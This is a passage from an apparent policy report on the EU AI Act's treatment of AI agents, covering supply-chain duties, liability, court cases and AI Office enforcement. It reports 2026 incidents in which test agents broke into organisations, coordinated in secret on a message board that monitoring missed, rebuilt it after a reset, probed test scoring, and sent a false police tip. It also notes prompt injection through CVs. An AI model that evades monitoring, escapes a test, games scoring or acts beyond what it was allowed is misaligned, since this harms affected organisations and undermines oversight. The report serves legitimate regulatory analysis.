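Many employers could make the last of these changes without noticing, because it requires no programming. Under a separate paragraph on regulated products, a manufacturer that sells a machine with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name is the provider of that component. Different rules apply to changes to the model, and a builder takes over the model maker's duties only if it retrains the model very extensively.

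Once a new provider replaces the original one, the original is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete by requiring the original provider, where relevant, to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors have good reason to include such a clause, since a consistent exclusion also helps keep their own product out of the high-risk tier. An employer that uses the system to rank applicants anyway has all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This is defensible as a penalty for ignoring a warning, but it does not protect the candidates,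 whose applications go through a system that nobody has assessed for hiring.

### What suppliers must share

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for it. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to this list by name in the Omnibus. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that release tools publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover GPAI models. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

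The Act does not specify what information is necessary. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, goes through the high-risk requirements and suggests what suppliers may need to provide. For risk management, a supplier could say which risks it has identified, what it has tested and which safeguards it has added. For accuracy and security, it could describe its component's known vulnerabilities and what makes the component perform worse.

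Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that it supplies on request. The hiring leak shows why a contract needs to cover both. The builder could not have asked about the weaker model because it didn't know anything had changed, so the model maker would have had to tell it. After the leak, the builder would need to request the model maker's logs, since a provider that accesses a model over the internet usually cannot see them. Article 73 obliges the provider to investigate a serious incident but, as Schnurr points out, places no matching duty on its suppliers. If the contract doesn't cover investigations, the builder may have to rely on the model maker's goodwill.

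Agents make such agreements harder to arrange. The builder of a hiring agent may buy a ready-made system that combines several models from companies it has never dealt with. The agent may also call a search engine or another web service while it runs. The builder can hardly sign a contract with every service's provider, and the providers may not know that they are helping to assess job applicants. Many web services are free to use but not open-source, so it is unclear whether any exemption covers them.

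Schnurr proposes that the provider make agreements only with its direct suppliers, which would collect what they need from their own suppliers. Only a company with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). This is more realistic than expecting a small builder to track down every company whose software its agent touches. However, Article 25(4) contains little about suppliers further up the chain, and the web services would have no duty at all. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading of Article 25(4), though that doesn't make the practical argument wrong.

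### The many-hands argument and the reply

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not adequately address fragmented responsibility. Model makers have more expertise and money, while builders and deployers know much more about where and how an agent will work. Agents widen this gap because model makers cannot foresee every combination of tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that software vendors in the United States have sometimes shifted the job of managing risks onto customers who had little practical control over them.

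The hiring leak shows the limits of disclosure. None of the four companies had seen this model, with this email tool and database, send out a list of applicants. Even if they had shared everything in the table, someone would still have had to put the facts together and test the combined system.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it assigns this job to the builder. As the provider, the builder must assess the whole system regardless of what its suppliers disclose, and it could have found the weakness by hiding instructions in a few test CVs. Required documentation gives it a starting point, and contracts can require suppliers to give notice of updates, provide access to logs and pay compensation if they conceal a fault. A builder that cannot get the information it needs can choose another supplier or decide not to build hiring systems.

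The reply is convincing when one company assembles a high-risk agent and has some choice of suppliers. It is less convincing for a builder with ten employees, which will usually have to accept a large model maker's standard terms. Article 25(4) also does not cover agents outside the high-risk tier. The builder of the shop's refund agent is entitled to the model maker's general documentation, but the supplier of its payment tool owes it nothing under the Act.

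The many-hands argument is strongest when nobody assembled the combination of agents that failed. For example, the employer's agent might arrange an interview with a candidate's personal agent, and the two might exchange medical details that neither person wanted to share. Each agent may have its own provider, but nobody is the provider of the two agents together.

### Who compensates the people harmed

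Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets. The 2,000 candidates can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The contracts between the companies do not either, because the candidates did not sign them.

A candidate's best route to compensation is probably Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial and non-financial harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as harm, and that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. If the employer and the builder are both responsible for the harm, the candidate can claim the full amount from either, without having to work out how the companies divided the work.

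The companies then have to divide the cost. Suppose a court awards each candidate €300, or €600,000 in total, and the builder pays. If the builder's contract limits the model maker's liability to one year's fees of €40,000, the builder could be left with at least €560,000, even if the model maker was half to blame. Contracts ensure that somebody pays, but who pays may depend more on bargaining power than on who could have prevented the harm.

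#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and each is liable for the full amount. A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that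 the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer remains liable for defects introduced by updates it controls, which matters for agents that change after sale.

The directive would still do little for the candidates. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so someone whom a hiring agent unfairly rejected would need to rely on another law. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Someone whose personal agent deleted years of family photographs could therefore have a claim.

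In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. This would have helped a rejected candidate who could not examine how the agent worked. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend largely on national law.

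#### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses one narrow part of the problem. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. If the leak had happened in California, the builder could not blame its agent, but the builder and the model maker could still blame each other, because the law does not say which of them is responsible.

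### Two court cases that point in different directions

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for many employers, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a company that screens applicants for an employer may itself have to answer for the results.

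*Amazon v. Perplexity* moves responsibility towards the user. Perplexity's browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer crime statute, and a similar California law. It also alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

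The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result depended on the data's route. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer had "accessed" Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity had not. The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

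The ruling covers only Amazon's chances of success, on early evidence, under the two computer access laws, and it leaves contract and tort claims open. Cooley notes that the outcome could differ if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. A court could therefore rule differently on a hiring agent that runs on its builder's servers.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity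 of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The ruling depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon proves it.

The move to contract law could expose users to legal claims. Amazon has also blocked Meta's assistant Muse, and according to a notice Constantin quotes, unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. A shopper who asks an agent to buy batteries is unlikely to have read the site's rules on AI, and knows far less than Perplexity or Amazon about what the agent does there. If courts generally treat the agent as the user's tool, it will be clear that the user acted, even though the user will often have the least control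 over the agent.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

If builders repeatedly made justified complaints to the AI Office that model makers had withheld information, that would support the critics, especially if the missing information had contributed to real failures. A lack of complaints would be harder to interpret, because a small builder may not want to antagonise the company whose model its product depends on. An anonymous survey of builders, or a sample of signed Article 25(4) agreements, would better show whether suppliers share what builders need.

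Investigations of serious incidents would be a more direct test. If an authority can establish from the companies' records why a hiring agent leaked its data, the division of roles is probably working. If each company's records cover only its own product and nobody can reconstruct the failure, the many-hands argument is largely right.

Court rulings will show whether the people harmed are compensated. Judges have yet to settle whether a language model counts as a component under the revised Product Liability Directive, or how readily they will presume a defect when several companies blame one another. It is also unclear how often a builder that compensates a victim will recover the money from the supplier at fault. This evidence will take time, because someone must first be harmed by a product released after 9 December 2026 and then take the case through a national court.

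## Whether authorities can check and enforce: the agent incidents of 2026

Courts act only after harm has happened and someone has sued. Supervisory authorities are supposed to act earlier, by checking whether companies follow the rules and intervening if they don't. The AI Office gained the power to do this for general-purpose models in August 2026, just as several companies were admitting that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Critics argue that these cases show how little authorities know beyond what companies tell them. Others think it is too early to judge, because enforcement has only just begun.

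### What happened and how it came to light

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

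Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. OpenAI had already had a warning. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring missed the message board for roughly two months, until an unrelated outage led staff to it. Staff reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

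OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, they wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, and it disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.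 In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

In the last case, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access in July when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October.

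| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic | End of July to 9 September |
| False tip to police | July | Anthropic | 9 October |
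| UK government test | July | AI Security Institute | Full account in October |

The April date comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, so it is less certain than the others. If the date is right, the organisation concerned may have waited over three months for an explanation. The public learned of the Hugging Face case within days largely because the victim was a technology company that could detect the intrusion, which few small businesses could have done, and was willing to announce it.

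### Which cases were serious incidents

The Code of Practice gives signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Act covers the models involved, the break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly qualifies. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably do too, although that depends largely on what the models reached.

Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether they met the five-day deadline, because the five days start when the provider learns that its model was involved. If Anthropic discovered an April break-in only in late July, a report sent within five days of that discovery would have been on time. A company that looks less carefully for incidents will therefore usually discover them later and have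 later deadlines.

The German wiki fits the definition less well. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web points out that the Code sets no clear deadline for cases in which a model does something unintended without concrete consequences. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. According to PYMNTS, the company has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

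The false police tip and the UK test would probably not count as serious incidents, because the police system marked the tip as spam and the software project came to no harm. A supervisor that relied on mandatory reports might therefore never have heard of them, even though both cases are evidence of how the models behave.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Most of these incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption protects the two companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Act's reach the central question in the EU's investigation.

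#### The narrow reading

Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He treats the model as unreleased and the test as internal, and reads the duty to report serious incidents as applying only to models already on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers also think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

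The exemption makes sense because developers have to test a dangerous ability before they can assess it, so requiring a full assessment before every test would be circular. But the exemption also covers the most demanding tests, which take place before release. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

#### The broad reading

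The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and available in Europe when it was tested. OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents.

This is a strong argument about Sol, but OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. The Commission might have to show that Sol's smaller part in the attack was a serious incident in itself, or that OpenAI should have covered such tests when it assessed Sol's risks. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

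Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a developer that gives its staff an agent for everyday work may come under the Act even if it never sells the agent, because supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. On his reading, the testing exemption ends once internal use begins, and only systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research remain exempt.

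Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open, and his argument has limits. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a company sells or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only if the company places them on the market. An internal agent could therefore be a regulated system while the company has no duties under Article 55 for the unreleased model inside it. A company's own use of a system must also be in the EU to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the US. Even Pistillo thinks testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, so his reading would not clearly cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

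#### Tests that escape into the real world

Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. OpenAI's agents affected a real company once they reached the internet, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory or simulated environment to collect reliable data. This definition describes a deliberate trial, whereas OpenAI intended its test to stay isolated.

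The narrow reading therefore fits the wording better, at least for the unreleased model, but the broad reading better fits the purpose, since legislators presumably exempted laboratory tests because they expected them to affect nobody outside the laboratory. The Commission's best case would probably concern how the companies assessed and secured models already on sale. Its case would also be stronger for practices that continued after 2 August 2026, because its power to fine model providers took effect after the July incidents.

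The false police tip did the least damage of the incidents, but it is the one where the exemption helps Anthropic least, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025.

### What the AI Office can do and what it has done

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview company staff. It can require a provider to correct any problem it finds and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission can fine providers for breaking the substantive rules, refusing corrective measures or giving incomplete information.

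| Power | What it allows | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Obtain documents and answers from a provider | Requests in August, October and November |
| Evaluation | Test a model, directly or through independent experts | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk | None announced |
| Market restrictions | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None announced |
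| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia, which had to answer questions on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects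 companies to have their documents ready.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November it asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

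These are sensible questions, but the first suggests that three months after gaining its powers, the Commission still relied on the companies to tell it how many incidents had occurred.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

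### How many people do the checking

Stan puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official's slightly different figures of 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. On either count, the AI Office has roughly one evaluator for each company that received a request in August.

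The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but Soares notes that they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In July, however, Fortune (2026) described the expansion as already under way.

In METR's investigation, three people examined a single week of agent activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes that OpenAI chose the week. There was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it. OpenAI paid for this analysis, which would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. Much of it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

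A formal evaluation would have an advantage over this arrangement because the AI Office could set the questions and fine a company that refused to cooperate. The office would still need people who can interpret the records and enough computing power to search them. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for incidents on this scale, but it would leave little time to check smaller companies.

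### Which authority supervises which agent

National market surveillance authorities supervise most agents. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises an agent if one company developed both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are some exceptions, such as AI in regulated products.

If OpenAI sells a coding agent built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. A software company built the hiring agent on another firm's model, so a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the agent leaked applicants' data, a data protection authority would also investigate. A company that replaces its own model with a competitor's could move its agent from the AI Office's supervision to a national authority's, even if customers see no change.

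Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division complicates jurisdiction and could delay intervention. If the hiring agent starts ranking women lower after a model update, the national authority can inspect the agent's logs and test its rankings, but the explanation may lie in the model. The AI Office can demand information about the model, but one biased hiring agent is not a systemic risk. Article 75 partly solves this by letting a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days, which should work if it already has the information or can get it quickly.

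A number of member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, national authorities have little to enforce against agents until December 2027 apart from the bans and the transparency rules. It is still unknown how well they can investigate a hiring agent.

The AI Office is also still working out its approach to agents. At a meeting on 16 November, it presented agents and AI companions as the two topics on which it might seek advice from the AI Act Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

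### Investigations and a lawsuit in the United States

American authorities have responded under general law. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

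California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times* reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Alabama has opened an investigation, according to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database.

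| | AI Office | FTC | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis or claim | AI Act's duties for model providers | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Inadequate safeguards led to a foreseeable attack |
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | OpenAI |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Assessing written answers | Collecting documents and testimony | Lawsuit filed |
| Main difficulty | Exemption for research and testing | Showing deception or unfair harm to consumers | Proving the allegations in court |

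The FTC does not have to prove that a model was on the market, so an internal test is not automatically outside its authority. But consumer law does not easily cover an attack on another company. The FTC would have an easier case if a developer had misled its customers about its safeguards.

California's lawsuit may eventually reveal more to the public than the EU's requests. In an American civil case, each side can compel the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and some of this evidence usually becomes public. The Commission has to protect companies' confidential information. But lawsuits can take years, and a settlement could leave the main questions unanswered.

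California sued about four months after the attack, before the Commission had opened a formal investigation, even though the EU has a detailed AI law. That law let the Commission put the same questions to more than 30 companies, including many that had reported no incidents, which a lawsuit against one company cannot do.

### Do authorities know only what companies tell them?

In November the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a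 model performed in tests. They also want the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its other powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

The Future Society also published early criticism of how the Act treats agents, so the letter does not independently confirm that criticism. The incidents nevertheless support its main point. OpenAI set the period that METR could study, and Anthropic reviewed its own tests. The AI Office learned about the German wiki only after outside researchers or OpenAI found out what the agents were doing. Küsters welcomes the two companies' willingness to disclose what happened to Hugging Face but calls it a weak foundation for a security regime.

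Honest companies can also fail to report incidents because they do not know about them. OpenAI did not notice the message board for two months, and Anthropic apparently began its review only after OpenAI's announcement. A larger fine for late reporting would not have helped in either case.

Authorities do have other sources, so the charge is too sweeping if it means they have none. Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help and published its own 23-page account, which Fortune (2026) describes. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The UK case shows that a government body with its own testers can observe dangerous behaviour directly, but also that those testers can cause incidents.

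Defenders of the Commission can add that it has had its powers for only four months. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings in December 2023, about four months after the largest platforms' duties began, and imposed the first fine two years later. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will be moving at about the same speed. It also needs evidence that will stand up in court, particularly since the companies have a serious argument about the research exemption.

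Two years is a long time for AI agents, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models since July, and the models in question may no longer be in use by the time of a fine. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years afterward. The Commission also faces political pressure against enforcement. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. This pressure makes caution understandable, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a delay is due to careful preparation or reluctance.

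The evidence so far supports the critics' claim that authorities depend heavily on companies to discover and explain incidents. It is too early to say that the AI Office will not enforce the rules. More requests for information will do little to settle the matter, because even a full answer can leave the AI Office with only the company's account.

### Steps that would show whether supervision works

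The first thing to watch is whether the Commission opens a formal investigation by the end of January and, if so, which duty it bases the case on. A case about risk assessment or security would suggest that the Commission thinks it can work around the research exemption. A case about late incident reports would test the exemption more directly. If the Commission opens no case, it should at least explain whether it found no breach or concluded that the Act did not apply.

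An evaluation would be more informative than either. The AI Office could test a released model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it, and compare the results with those in the provider's Model Report. It could also ask for the original logs of an incident and choose which weeks to examine. METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder. If the AI Office never checks a company's account in this way, it will be hard to answer the open letter's complaint.

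Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur before a model's release. The Commission could do this fairly quickly, although a company that considers itself exempt could ignore guidance. Closing the gap completely would probably require amending the Act.

The AI Office's 38 extra posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the office would still have to fill them with people who know how to test agents. Documents from the California lawsuit may confirm or contradict what OpenAI told the Commission. A serious contradiction would strongly support the critics, but it would also give the Commission grounds for a fine, because the Act penalises misleading answers.

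The next escape by an agent will also test the reporting rules. They will have improved on what happened in 2026 if the developer notices the escape within hours, tells the affected organisation and the AI Office within days, and gives investigators the original records, rather than leaving the victim to work out alone what happened.

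## Whether meeting the rules shows that an agent can be trusted

Even if the AI Office had all the staff and records it wanted, it could establish only that a company had met its duties. Whether the company's agent is trustworthy depends instead on how well the evidence shows that it will behave as its users and the people it affects are entitled to expect.

Calling an agent "compliant" may mean that its maker followed the required procedures or that the agent itself meets a legal standard. Buyers may also take the word to mean that evidence shows the agent behaves well in use. Any of these claims can be true of an agent while another is false, as four invented examples show.

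| Agent | Maker followed the AI Act's procedures | Agent meets the AI Act's standard | Agent behaves well in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring agent with a complete file and a signed declaration, whose stop button freezes under heavy load | Yes | No, because of Article 14 | Yes, until someone needs the button |
| A hiring agent that meets Articles 9 to 15, but whose builder never signed a declaration or registered it | No | Yes | Yes |
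| The shop's refund agent, if it identifies itself as AI but marks difficult complaints as resolved to reach a target | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employer's home-made hiring agent that passes an independent fairness test but keeps no logs | No | No, because of Article 12 | Yes |

The refund agent is the most worrying of the four. The Act requires so little of agents outside the high-risk tier that a customer who knows the agent complies still knows almost nothing about how it handles complaints.

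Legislators allowed for the possibility that a compliant system is unsafe, even in the high-risk tier. Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk.

### What compliance certifies

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system under Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It also examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. No outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale, so the CE mark on a hiring agent will mean that its provider has declared it compliant.

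Self-assessment has some advantages, since the builder knows the agent best and risks a fine if its declaration is wrong. But the builder also has a commercial reason to settle doubtful points in its own favour. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that providers' wide discretion, together with industry's role in writing the standards, could weaken the Act's constraints on agents.

#### The draft standards

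An agent that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the agent must produce evidence that it falls short.

Nannini and colleagues list the drafts most relevant to agents, whose numbers carry the prefix "prEN" until publication.

| Draft | Subject | Article | State in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Public enquiry completed |
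| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Working draft |

The draft that was furthest along, the quality management standard, had the least to do with how an agent behaves. It describes how a company should organise its work, such as who approves a release and how staff handle complaints, but a well-organised company can still build a poor agent.

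To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. This leaves fewer chances to correct them. OWASP's list of attacks on agents, for example, appeared too late to inform the drafting of prEN 18282, and Nannini and colleagues found that the working documents did not reflect it. Unless the drafters account for the list before publication, a builder could gain the presumption of conformity on cybersecurity with an agent that is vulnerable to some of the best-known attacks.

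#### Why signing the Code gives no presumption

The AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. Under Articles 53 and 55, the provider of a general-purpose model may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but following the code does not mean that compliance is presumed. A harmonised standard also has to pass a vote by the standards organisations' national members, whereas independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code in under a year.

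A signature on the Code is also only a promise about future conduct. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. Both companies had already signed the Code. The Code deals with models, so a builder that advertises that it uses a signatory's model hasn't shown anything about the tools and permissions it added.

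### The argument that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk

One stated purpose of the EU AI Act is to promote trustworthy AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks.

Under Article 9, a provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider usually makes that judgement. Suppose the hiring agent wrongly rejects one good candidate in 50. The provider may find this acceptable, and so may an employer that still fills every vacancy, but the rejected candidates may not. The Act does not require the provider to obtain their agreement. Candidates' reasons to trust the agent also depend on matters outside the risk assessment, such as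 whether the employer would correct a mistake.

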